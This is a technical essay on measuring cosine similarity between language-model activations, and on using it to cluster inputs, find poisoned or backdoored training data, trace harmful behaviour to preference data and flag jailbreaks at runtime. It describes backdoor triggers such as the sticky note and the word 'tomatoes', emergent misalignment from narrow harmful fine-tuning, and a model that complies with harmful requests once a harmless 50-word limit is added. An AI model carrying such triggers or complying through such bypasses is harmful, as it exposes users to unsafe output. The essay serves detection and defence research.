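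**Centring** works with a fairly small reference set. The average over n reference vectors has some error, and subtracting it adds the same error to every new vector, so unrelated vectors score about 1/(n + 1) instead of 0. This is 0.01 with 100 reference vectors and 0.5 with one, which is the same false similarity that arises when two differences share a baseline. Centring a small set of inputs on its own average makes scores too low instead. The centred vectors must sum to zero, so n vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −1/(n − 1), and two inputs always score −1. The choice of reference texts also matters, because if they are all harmful requests, centring removes whatever harmful requests have in common.

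Centring is not enough at tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA-2 7B, the two large coordinates average 2,557 and −1,507 across texts, with standard deviations of about 141 and 83. Ordinary coordinates vary by only about 0.5, so after centring, the two large coordinates would still account for about 96 per cent of the squared length.

**Standardising** corrects both the offset and the unequal variation, but it gives a coordinate that barely varies, perhaps only through rounding noise, the same weight as one with a clear signal. The result also depends on how common special tokens are in the reference sample. Suppose a coordinate is 2,500 at special tokens and near zero elsewhere. If one reference token in 100 is special, the coordinate's standardised value at special tokens is about 10, which is harmless among 4,096 coordinates. If one in 10,000 is special, the value is about 100, and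 its square exceeds the combined squares of all the other coordinates. It is better to exclude special tokens, or to compare them only with tokens of the same kind, using μ and σ computed from those tokens.

Dropping coordinates is simple and easy to report, but you have to choose how many to drop. Ranking coordinates by their average contribution also misses any that vary widely around zero, because their positive and negative contributions cancel out. Ranking by variance after centring catches them. Removing leading directions is more general and handles cases where the dominant direction spans several coordinates. Mu and Viswanath proposed this for word vectors in 2018 and suggested removing about d/100 directions from d-dimensional vectors.

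**Whitening**, the most extensive of these corrections, gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations between coordinates. It underlies both the Mahalanobis distance used in anomaly detection and an inner product for comparing concept directions. But it needs a lot of data. At width 4,096, the covariance matrix C has 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are 4,096 or fewer reference vectors. Even with twice as many vectors as coordinates, sampling noise can make directions of equal variance have estimated variances from 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value. Whitening would then amplify the directions with the smallest estimates too much. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of C, which limits the amplification.

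**Rank correlation** replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector and correlates the two lists of ranks. With D_i for the difference between the two ranks of coordinate i,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D_i² / (d(d² − 1))

In the worked example, the coordinate with value 180 ranks first in every vector, but it adds only 0.004 to the rank correlation, compared with 0.986 to the cosine. However, using ranks does not remove a shared pattern spread over many coordinates. If hundreds of coordinates each have a modest offset that is the same for all inputs, the ranks of unrelated vectors will still agree.

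Timkey and van Schijndel compared most of these corrections on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and measured how well the models' similarity scores matched the ratings. Standardising worked best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most places but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a lot. Removing seven leading directions failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Using ranks improved the match in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. After correction, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so some earlier reports that late layers lose word meaning were probably artefacts of using uncorrected cosine similarity.

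### When a correction is worth making

The most systematic comparison so far is *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, June 2026), which tested 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models, using seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. It grouped the models by the share of total variance in their most variable coordinate. Nine models had more than 1 per cent there ("crowded") and ten had less ("well spread"). The figures below are rank correlations with the labels, averaged over models and datasets.

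| Measure | Crowded models | Well-spread models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Change with rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Change with sum of absolute differences | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Change with raw dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |
| Change with cosine after removing ten leading directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

Removing the leading directions and keeping the cosine helped the crowded models more than switching to ranks did. It shrank the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 per cent, so the choice of directions matters. The loss of 0.014 in the well-spread models shows that leading directions can carry real information and that correcting by default can make results worse.

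The gain from switching measures correlated much more strongly with the variance share (0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case) than with anisotropy (0.69). Multilingual-E5-large has an anisotropy of 0.707 but only 0.2 per cent of its variance in the top coordinate, and needs no correction. Qwen2.5 7B has a lower anisotropy, 0.572, but a variance share of 15 per cent, and it gained 0.067. This fits the worked example, in which a constant offset pushes all scores towards 1 without ruining their order. The 1 per cent threshold separates these 19 models on short, mostly English texts, but it may not hold for the middle layers of a chat model, or for questions about behaviour instead of sentence meaning.

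Raw cosine also works in speech models despite high anisotropy. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words by comparing vectors from the speech model XLSR-53. Each word occurred in ten recordings. At the best layer, 55 per cent of the top ten results contained the word, against 17 per cent with standard acoustic features. Both figures include the recording that the query came from, which is easy to find. The search also worked in the last layers, where the cosines were nearly identical.

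For language model activations, I therefore expect the following steps to be enough for most purposes. The first are to leave out the special tokens, centre the activations, and then measure the top coordinate's share of the variance. If that share is more than about 1 per cent, the next step is to standardise or remove a few directions, and then to check on separate data that known similar pairs now score higher relative to unrelated ones. Whitening is worth trying only with tens of thousands of reference vectors.

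### Coordinate scales that training leaves free

Cosine similarity can also be arbitrary, even without any extreme values. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two. For example, if two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (6, 2), the predictions are 8 and 4, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2, 2). The predictions are still 8 and 4, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate this way instead would make it −0.8. If training depends only on the predictions, nothing in the data determines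 which of these cosines is right.

The freedom to choose these scales depends on how training penalises large weights. Steck and colleagues prove that it exists if the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices. In one special case, a permitted choice of scales makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as ordinary weight decay does, the scales are fixed and the cosines are unique, though not necessarily good measures of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

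*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training, not from the cosine. If training itself scales vectors to length one, as it does for many sentence-embedding models, coordinates can't be stretched freely because stretching would break that constraint. Scaling to length one after training does not help. This main point is correct, although one illustration in the paper wrongly claims that stretching both items leaves their dot product unchanged (in the example above, it goes from 0 to 8). The argument gives little support for using cosine similarity on hidden layers, because language models are not trained to make the cosines of their activations meaningful.

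The argument does not apply exactly to a transformer's residual stream. If we multiplied one coordinate by 3 wherever a block writes to it and divided it by 3 wherever a block reads it, the model's outputs would change. This is because each block first divides the whole vector by its length, and stretching one coordinate changes that length by a different factor for each token. In models whose normalisation only divides by length, we can rotate the whole stream without changing the outputs, but rotation also leaves cosines unchanged.

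In other parts of the network, coordinates can be rescaled without changing what the model computes. After dividing by length, the normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues note can be merged into the next weight matrix without changing the model. Vectors read just after that step therefore have arbitrary coordinate scales. The same holds inside the feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models, where one matrix can triple an inner coordinate and the next can undo it. For the value vectors in attention, which hold the information that one token passes to another, a later matrix can undo even arbitrary mixing of coordinates within a head. Weight decay usually favours some scales over others, but which ones it favours depends on the training recipe rather than on what the coordinates mean.

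Standardising completely removes the free-scale problem, because multiplying a coordinate by 3 also multiplies its standard deviation by 3. Whitening removes the mixing problem as well. This benefit is minor for the residual stream, but it is a good reason to correct cosines inside blocks even when no coordinate stands out.

### Nearest neighbours in high dimensions

Many methods use cosines only to find the most similar inputs, and high dimension causes two more problems for them. The first is that the distances between points become nearly equal. For points with d independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points is only about 1/√(2d) of its average. At d = 4,096 this is 1.1 per cent, so the nearest of 1,000 unrelated points is only about 4 per cent closer than the average one, and being the nearest is very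 weak evidence of similarity.

Bunching is harmful mainly when most coordinates are irrelevant to the question. Suppose two groups of inputs differ by one standard deviation in each of 100 coordinates out of 4,096. This adds 100 to the squared distance between members of different groups, in units of the variance, but random variation in that distance is about 181, so many individual comparisons will be wrong. If the groups differ in 1,000 coordinates, the added distance is more than five times the random variation and the neighbours are reliable. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. By one measure in Parupudi's data, GPT-2's sentence vectors use only about two of their 768 dimensions. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including thousands that may be noise, so it can make bunching worse even though it corrects anisotropy.

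The second problem is hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. With raw cosine, a hub is often an input whose vector lies unusually close to the average direction. Suppose every vector is a shared part of length 1 plus an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Unrelated vectors score 0.5, and two related inputs whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.2 score (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. An input whose individual part has length only 0.5 scores 1/(√1.25 × √2) = 0.63 with every other input, so it ranks above the related inputs. After centring, the related pair scores 0.2 and the hub scores about 0.

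Hubs can remain after centring, but counting how often each input appears in the others' lists of ten nearest neighbours helps find them. The average count is always ten, so an input that appears 300 times is probably a hub. Keeping only mutual neighbours, where each input is on the other's list, removes most hub links because a hub's own list has only ten places. Counting how many neighbours two inputs share also tends to work better than using the raw score.

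### When the discarded length matters

All of these corrections still compare only the vectors' directions, which seems to be fine for sentence meaning. In Parupudi's tests, the raw dot product, which also uses length, did worst of all 19 measures, and scaling every vector to length one barely changed the gains from the better measures. But Steck and colleagues mention studies in which the dot product beat the cosine, so whether using length helps probably depends on how the model learned to use it.

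Transformer blocks normalise the activation vector before processing it, so their outputs depend mostly on its direction. But those outputs are added to the unnormalised vector, so later layers turn an unusually long vector less. An output of length 0.3, at right angles to the vector, turns a vector of length 1 by 17 degrees and a vector of length 10 by only 1.7 degrees. Length can also show how strongly a feature is active if that feature makes up most of the vector, and it distinguishes tokens with massive activations from ordinary ones. Recording the length alongside the cosine takes little extra compute or storage. The length should be measured before standardising or whitening and compared with that of other tokens at the same layer and position, because lengths differ widely between layers and positions.

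## Grouping inputs by the similarity of their activations

Researchers can use activation vectors to group many inputs without choosing the groups in advance. This can help them find poisoned training examples, trace a behaviour to the training data that caused it, or predict which prompts a model will answer badly after fine-tuning. But the groups may reflect only the topic or layout of the text, and ruling that out takes most of the effort.

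### The procedure

The researcher extracts one vector per input, always using the same layer and the same rule for choosing tokens. They then apply any correction the layer needs and scale each vector to length one. After this scaling, clustering software that offers only Euclidean distance will group the inputs by angle.

The most common clustering method is k-means. It starts from k centroids, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. When vectors of length one point in different directions, their average is shorter than one, and the more they differ, the shorter it is. An input at right angles to every centroid is closest to the shortest centroid, so inputs that resemble none of the groups collect in the group whose vectors differ most. Scaling the centroids back to length one at each step prevents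 this.

For a single input of interest, such as a prompt that produced a strange answer, it is simpler to list its nearest neighbours, after checking for hubs. To compare new inputs with a whole group, one can rank them by their cosine with the group's centroid. Let u₁, …, u_n be the group's vectors, scaled to length one, c their average, and x a new vector of length one. Then

x · c = (x·u₁ + … + x·u_n) / n

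which is the average cosine between x and the members. The cosine between x and c is this number divided by ‖c‖, which is the same for every x. Ranking by cosine with the centroid therefore gives the same order as ranking by average cosine with the members, at the cost of one comparison instead of n.

A centroid can be a poor summary of a group with several parts. If half the members are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the centroid points along (0.71, 0.71). A new input in that direction has a cosine of 1 with the centroid, higher than the 0.71 of the group's own members, even though it isn't close to any of them. Comparing the input with its nearest neighbours instead of the centroid avoids this error.

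k-means always returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any. The silhouette score helps to choose the number. For each input, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette score near 1 means the input clearly belongs to its group, and a score near 0 means it fits the nearest other group about equally well. To choose the number of groups, k, one can compute the average score over all inputs for several values of k and take the k with the highest average. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN determine the number of groups from the data and leave isolated inputs ungrouped.

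Someone then has to read inputs from each group and describe what they have in common. The sample should include random members and some from the edge of the group, because reading only those nearest the centroid makes the group look more uniform than it is. A good test of the description is whether a second person can use it to assign inputs they have not seen to the right group.

### Activation clustering and poisoned training data

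This use of activations goes back to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which describes a defence for image and text classifiers against an attacker who can add mislabelled examples to the training set but cannot alter the training process. In one case, the attacker adds a picture of a sticky note to photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit sign.

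Genuine speed limits and poisoned stop signs now end up in the same class, but for different reasons. In a genuine speed limit the network detects the features of a speed limit. In a poisoned image it detects the features of a stop sign together with the note. Activation clustering looks for this difference in the training data:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the last hidden layer as one vector.
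3. Separate the vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce the number of dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of each other.
5. Split each class into two groups with k-means.
6. Decide whether one of the two groups is poisoned.

On handwritten digits, using only the last hidden layer worked better than adding earlier ones, which mostly carry low-level features of the image.

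K-means splits clean classes too, so the last step, deciding whether a class is poisoned, matters most. The check that needs the least computation is to compare the sizes of the two groups. In the experiments, k-means separated poisoned examples from legitimate ones more than 99 per cent of the time, so a class with 10 per cent poison splits into groups of roughly 10 and 90 per cent. Clean classes tended to split into halves of similar size. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well the two groups fit the data and should be higher for a poisoned class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 if no trusted data are available to set one. Both checks assume that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

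The most informative check also takes the most computation, because it requires training a new network on the data without the suspect group. The new network then classifies the removed examples. It has never learned the trigger, so it will classify most of the poisoned images as stop signs. If it assigns more of the removed examples to some other class than to the class on their label, the group is treated as poisoned, and that other class is the one the attacker took the images from.

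Activation clustering uses Euclidean distance because it relies on k-means, which represents each group by its average, the point with the smallest total squared Euclidean distance to the group's members. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions first because distances between points become more alike in high-dimensional spaces. This reduction also centres the data, which is a good reason not to switch to cosine afterwards. Points close to the average end up near the origin, where a small change in position can greatly change a point's direction. Suppose 10 per cent of a class is poisoned and lies one unit away from the rest along some direction. After centring, the clean examples average −0.1 along it and the poisoned ones 0.9. If each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a boundary halfway between the averages misplaces 0.6 per cent of the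 clean examples. An angle measured from the origin depends only on the sign along this direction, and 31 per cent of the clean examples have the wrong sign.

The method also needs examples of the attack in the data. A model can have exploitable triggers that nobody planted, in which case the training set contains no poisoned group to find. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 models from the internet, all trained on clean data, and found at least one such natural backdoor in each. Adding the single word "tomatoes" flipped a sentiment classifier's output on 90 per cent of test reviews. A patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made an image classifier assign 94 per cent of 50,000 validation images to the same wrong class. The paper's search method found 315 natural backdoors, while existing scanners found at most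 65. Those scanners search for triggers rather than cluster activations, so the comparison does not test activation clustering. However, Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset, and a slight excess of some word in negative reviews would not form a separate cluster of mislabelled examples.

A recent variant does use cosine. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, studied a small network that classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious. Instead of raw activations, they cluster how much each input feature contributes to the output. In a network whose units either pass their input on or output zero, the score for a given input is a weighted sum of its features. The contribution of feature j is then

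φ_j = β_j x_j

where x_j is the feature's value and β_j the rate at which the score changes with it. They apply principal component analysis with a cosine kernel, which is equivalent to scaling each list of contributions to length one before the usual analysis, and then cluster with HDBSCAN. Cosine suits this data because two records with contributions (4, 1) and (8, 2) rely on the same features to the same relative degree, and only the confidence of the prediction differs.

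The method treats the largest cluster as normal behaviour. For every other cluster, it lists the features whose average contribution differs most from that in the largest cluster, and an analyst checks these for suspicious patterns such as a single repeated value. In the experiments, it was enough for 1 per cent of the records to contain the trigger. A list of features is easier to interpret than a group of activation vectors, but Høyheim and colleagues note that an analyst still needs knowledge of the field to tell a planted backdoor from an accidental bias.

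### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A language model's inputs may have no class labels to cluster within, and the investigator may not know what behaviour to look for. Xiao and Aranguri's difference vectors help with both problems. They compared OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data, before and after a training stage that used 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They computed a behaviour vector for each prompt whose answer changed and a datapoint vector for each training pair.

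To find unexpected behaviours, they took random samples of a few hundred behaviour vectors and a few hundred datapoint vectors, with the activations of all layers joined, and computed the cosine between each behaviour vector and each datapoint vector. This gives a table with a row for each test prompt and a column for each training example. They then clustered the rows and the columns separately by Euclidean distance. Two prompts therefore fall in the same cluster if the same training examples push the model towards the new answer for each, even if the prompts have little in common.

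Two of the most prominent groups were about style. The later model had learned to put headings in bold in one group and to give longer replies to short greetings in the other. Separate counts confirmed both changes. After the training stage, bold markers rose from 1.1 to about 6.1 per response, and replies to greetings grew from 20 to about 34 tokens. A third group consisted of harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier model refused and the later one carried out. In the matching training examples, a harmful answer was preferred to a refusal. The same groups appeared in other random samples.

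Some of these prompts shared a pattern that ordinary safety tests would miss. The later model refused a harmful request on its own but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 such prompts at one layer and ranked all the training pairs by their cosine with the average. Then they removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched the preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the training stage from the start. Without any intervention, 7.63 per cent of responses to 120 test prompts were harmful. With it, the percentages were:

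| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Similarity of gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Cosine with the behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Cosine gave the lowest rates of harmful responses when 30,000 pairs were removed, but it was clearly worse than both alternatives when only 3,000 were removed. It is therefore better at finding a broad region of bad data than at picking out the worst examples. Its computing cost was about 30 dollars, compared with 320 for gradients and 500 for the language model's ratings. The results for switching are less regular. With 12,000 switched pairs, cosine left 6.33 per cent harmful responses, compared with 5.16 per cent for random switching. The reported uncertainty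 comes from resampling the test prompts and does not cover variation between training runs. Random removal produced rates from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent, so differences of about one percentage point between methods may not be meaningful.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found much less consistent results with plain similarity between representations. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 school science questions. In one experiment, 500 poisoned examples combined a context phrase, a trigger phrase and a wrong answer, while another 500 had a trigger phrase in a different context and kept the right answer. The task was to rank the poisoned examples first, given the prompts whose answers were to be explained. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of poisoned examples among those ranked so far, averaged over the points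 in the list where each poisoned example appears. A random ranking would score about 0.10.

Representation similarity scored 0.492 with triggered prompts, though with a standard deviation of 0.283 over three training runs. With clean prompts it scored 0.075, which is below chance. In another experiment, with 500 examples that had wrong answers and 500 that had explanations copied from other questions, it scored 0.100 and 0.102.

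The pattern makes sense if the score depends only on the text of the prompts. A triggered prompt resembles poisoned examples because both contain the trigger. It also resembles the harmless examples with a trigger, which the method wrongly selected about twice as often as random selection would. A clean prompt resembles clean examples more than triggered ones, so the poisoned examples rank lower. A wrong answer does not change the question. If two training examples ask how long a car key is, and one answers "2 inches" and the other "2 feet", training on them pushes the model in opposite directions, but both are equally similar to any new question.

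Li, Zhao and colleagues express this with an approximation for the influence of a training example on a behaviour. For a model with a single output it reads

influence ≈ −η × (behaviour signal) × (similarity) × (training signal)

where η is the size of the training step. The behaviour signal is how fast the behaviour of interest changes with the model's output, and the training signal is how fast the example's training loss changes with the output. Representation similarity keeps only the middle factor. When Li, Zhao and colleagues put both signals back, the score for finding wrong answers rose from 0.100 to 0.984, and the score for wrong explanations from 0.102 to 0.509. Adding either signal alone usually made things worse.

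This probably also explains why Xiao and Aranguri had more success. Their vectors are differences between answers, so the datapoint vector contains the direction training pushes the model, and the behaviour vector contains the direction the model changed. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of the cosine but doesn't change the similarity between two prompts. Plain similarity can still be useful if the cause is visible in the input. With Llama 3.1 8B, it found the poisoned examples better than the best gradient method (0.626 against 0.464), but with Gemma 2 9B it reached only 0.258.

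### Distance to the fine-tuning data

Similarity to training data may also predict, before fine-tuning, how a model will behave afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on narrow harmful data (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports), for a total of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They wanted to know which unrelated prompts would then receive harmful answers.

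They started with 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when instructed to be evil. For each prompt, they took the activation vector at the last token in the model before fine-tuning and computed its cosine distance from the centroid of the fine-tuning prompts' activations. Another language model rated the harmfulness of each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's distance with its average harmfulness.

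The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, so prompts closer to the fine-tuning data received more harmful answers. Without fine-tuning, the correlation for the same models was −0.07. The relation held at many layers, although the average uses the best layer for each model.

Distance may still predict the answer to a single prompt poorly, because the correlation appears to be between group averages, and averaging removes most of the variation that distance cannot explain. If the correlation for single prompts were only −0.23, averaging over groups of 20 would strengthen it to about −0.73, assuming that the remaining variation is independent between prompts. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which kinds of prompt to test than for judging individual prompts.

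Cosine and Euclidean distance gave opposite results for Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on insecure code. At the layer studied, the activation vectors had an average length of about 62,000, and their cosines lay between 0.95 and 0.99. Because the angles varied so little, Euclidean distance mostly measured differences in length, and prompts that were more distant by this measure received more harmful answers. Cosine distance still had the expected negative correlation with harmfulness, despite its narrow range.

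Li and colleagues also checked whether distance reflects how open-ended a prompt is, since a request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. They had a language model rate the open-endedness of each prompt. Open-ended prompts had a strong tendency to lie closer to the fine-tuning data for three of the datasets, probably because these consist of people asking for advice, but not for insecure code. Eight of the 12 combinations use one of those three datasets, and in them the correlation may come partly from open-endedness.

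A partial correlation can separate the two. With r_dh for the correlation between distance and harmfulness, and r_do and r_ho for their correlations with open-endedness, it is

r = (r_dh − r_do r_ho) / √((1 − r_do²)(1 − r_ho²))

Suppose open-endedness has a correlation of −0.7 with distance and 0.7 with harmfulness. Then distance and harmfulness would have a correlation of −0.49 even if they were otherwise unrelated. Controlling for open-endedness would reduce an observed correlation of −0.50 to −0.02, and one of −0.73 to −0.47.

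Another comparison makes open-endedness a less likely explanation, though not for every model. Li and colleagues instructed four models to be evil without fine-tuning them. On the unfiltered 2,000 prompts, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure code averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. If distance only measured how much room a prompt leaves for harm, it should have predicted harmfulness in both cases. But the correlations for individual models under the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo 3.1 32B, distance predicted harmful answers as well under that instruction as it did after fine-tuning.

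The correlation between distance and harmfulness also nearly disappears when the meaning of the prompt stays the same. Li and colleagues made 100 paraphrases of each of eight questions. Within a question, the correlation was −0.23, −0.03 and 0.07 in the three models tested, although harmfulness varied a lot between versions of the same questions when they added random tokens. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness from the activations did better on the paraphrases, with correlations of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.33. The activations therefore contain some information about harmfulness, but distance from a centroid mostly reflects large differences in subject and type of request.

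### When groups reflect topic or format

The largest differences between activation vectors usually come from a text's topic, language and format. Prompts written in code, in Arabic or as a long story differ from ordinary English questions in many ways unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Length also matters, because averaging over more tokens raises the cosine similarity. If one of these features correlates with the behaviour in the data, inputs grouped by that feature will appear to be grouped by behaviour.

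For example, suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 2, a behaviour part of length 1 and an individual part of length 1, and that different formats, behaviours and individual parts are all at right angles to each other. The middle column of the table gives the cosines of the raw vectors. The right-hand column gives the cosines after subtracting each format's average from its vectors, assuming both behaviours are equally common in both formats.

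| Pair of inputs | Raw cosine | Format average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, same format | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Different behaviour, same format | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Same behaviour, different format | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Different behaviour, different format | 0.00 | −0.33 |

K-means with two groups, run on the raw vectors, will separate the inputs by format. If every harmful example is in code and every harmless one in prose, only the top and bottom rows of the table occur. The cosines are then 0.83 within a behaviour and 0 between behaviours, so cosine similarity appears to detect harmful behaviour very well. Subtracting each format's average would not help, because it would also remove the difference between behaviours. Separating the two effects requires data in which format and behaviour vary independently.

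Matched prompts provide such data on a small scale. Each pair differs in the property of interest and as little as possible in anything else, such as the same request with and without the 50-word limit. If most pairs split between groups in the same way, topic cannot be the reason. Xiao and Aranguri did something similar by pairing a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt. When they added the average difference in activations to the earlier model's activations, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0 to 29 per cent for requests with a distracting instruction, but hardly changed for requests without one. A direction for harmful topics in general would probably have affected both kinds of request.

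**Rewriting the same content in a new format** tests how much the format contributes. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice. In one dataset of odd tastes, for example, a question about what music the model likes became a request to write a function called preferred_music_style, which returned the original answer as text. The code versions caused less misalignment after fine-tuning in every case, and the average difference between formats was 52.5 per cent. They were also much farther from the advice datasets in activation space. Format is therefore part of the cause of the misalignment here, and removing it from the vectors would make the prediction worse. But if the claim is that two inputs share a harmful intent, they should still be grouped together after the format changes.

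**A text-embedding baseline** tests whether the model's activations provide information beyond what the text provides. A text-embedding model is a separate network that turns a passage into a vector according to its meaning. The researcher repeats the analysis with these vectors, keeping the inputs, clustering method and number of groups the same. If the new groups predict the behaviour equally well, the result is about the texts and didn't require the activations of the model under study. This check would be especially valuable for the distance experiment, because its vectors come from a model that has not yet been fine-tuned. A researcher could also measure the distances in Gemma and test whether they predict harmfulness in Qwen.

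The toxicity ratings in Xiao and Aranguri's comparison are a text baseline, since the language model that gave them read only the text. The ratings worked better than cosine similarity for choosing 3,000 pairs to remove, but worse for choosing 30,000. A text baseline should also include the simplest features, such as length, language and whether the prompt contains code. If those features alone reproduce most of the groups, the next step is to cluster again within one language and one format, using texts of similar length.

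## Flagging unusual inputs while a model is running

Clustering needs a collection of inputs, but a company that runs a chatbot has to judge each input as it arrives. A runtime detector does this by comparing the input's activation vector with those of inputs in a trusted reference set. It doesn't need examples of misbehaviour, so in principle it can catch a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger.

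### From reference set to alarm

The reference inputs should resemble the traffic the model will receive, and someone should have checked the model's answers to them. The operator records one activation vector per reference input, always from the same layer and token position. The operator then uses these vectors to give each new input a score, which is low for normal inputs and high for unusual ones.

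To set the threshold, the operator can set aside some reference inputs, score them, and choose the value that only 1 per cent of them exceed. Similar traffic will then cause false alarms about 1 per cent of the time. With n inputs set aside and a target rate p, the actual false-alarm rate varies around p with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a target of 1 per cent, this is 0.7 percentage points with 200 inputs and 0.1 with 10,000.

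The operator also has to decide how the system responds to an alarm. It can log the input, run a slower check, ask a person to review it, or replace the answer with a fallback message. Replacing answers requires a much lower false-alarm rate than logging, because each false alarm withholds an answer the user should have received, while an unnecessary log entry does almost no harm.

A detector that reads only the last prompt token can flag an input before the model produces any output, but it misses behaviour that develops later. *TrajGuard* (2026) averages the activations over the last three tokens and scores the result at every step of the answer. Scoring more often creates more chances for a false alarm. If each step independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 39 per cent of normal 500-token answers would trigger at least one. Neighbouring steps are not independent, so the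 real figure would be lower, but it is safer to set the threshold using the highest score from each normal answer.

### Ways to score an input

Let x be the new activation vector and c the centroid of the reference set. Let z be x scaled to unit length, and let z₍ₖ₎ be the k-th closest reference vector to z when the reference vectors are also scaled to unit length. Let r be a unit vector along a known direction, such as the difference of means for refusal. C is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors, and σ_i is the standard deviation of coordinate i.

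| Score | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to the centroid | 1 − cos(x, c) | Hundreds of normal inputs |
| Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour | ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ | Normal inputs, all kept in storage |
| Cosine with a known direction | cos(x − c, r) | Normal inputs and examples of the behaviour |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((x − c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − c)) | Many more normal inputs than coordinates |
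| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | √(Σ ((x_i − c_i)/σ_i)²) | Hundreds of normal inputs |

Cosine distance to the centroid takes the least work, but it fails if the operator centres the activations on the average of the reference set, because the centroid then becomes the zero vector, which has no direction. The operator should instead subtract the average of a broader sample of text, so that the centroid points towards whatever distinguishes the reference inputs from text in general.

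The nearest-neighbour score suits a reference set with several distinct parts, such as recipes and programming questions, which a single centroid would summarise poorly. Because the vectors have length one, the score depends only on the k-th highest cosine similarity between the input and the reference set. Using k = 10 instead of k = 1 prevents a single odd reference input from making everything near it look normal.

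A known direction is useful for catching a known behaviour but may miss others. *SALLIE* (2026) tests detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It includes a similar baseline with two centroids, one for attacks and one for harmless inputs. At each of layers 1 to 24, the baseline computes how much closer the input is to the attack centroid than to the harmless one in cosine distance, then averages these differences.

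The cosine with a known direction also shrinks when an input is unusual in other ways. Suppose an input differs from the centroid by a vector of length 64, with a component of 4 along the harmful direction. The cosine is 0.06, or four times the standard deviation for random directions at width 4,096. If the same request comes in an unfamiliar language, the difference might have length 128, which lowers the cosine to 0.03. The dot product (x − c)·r is 4 in both cases, so it may be the better score.

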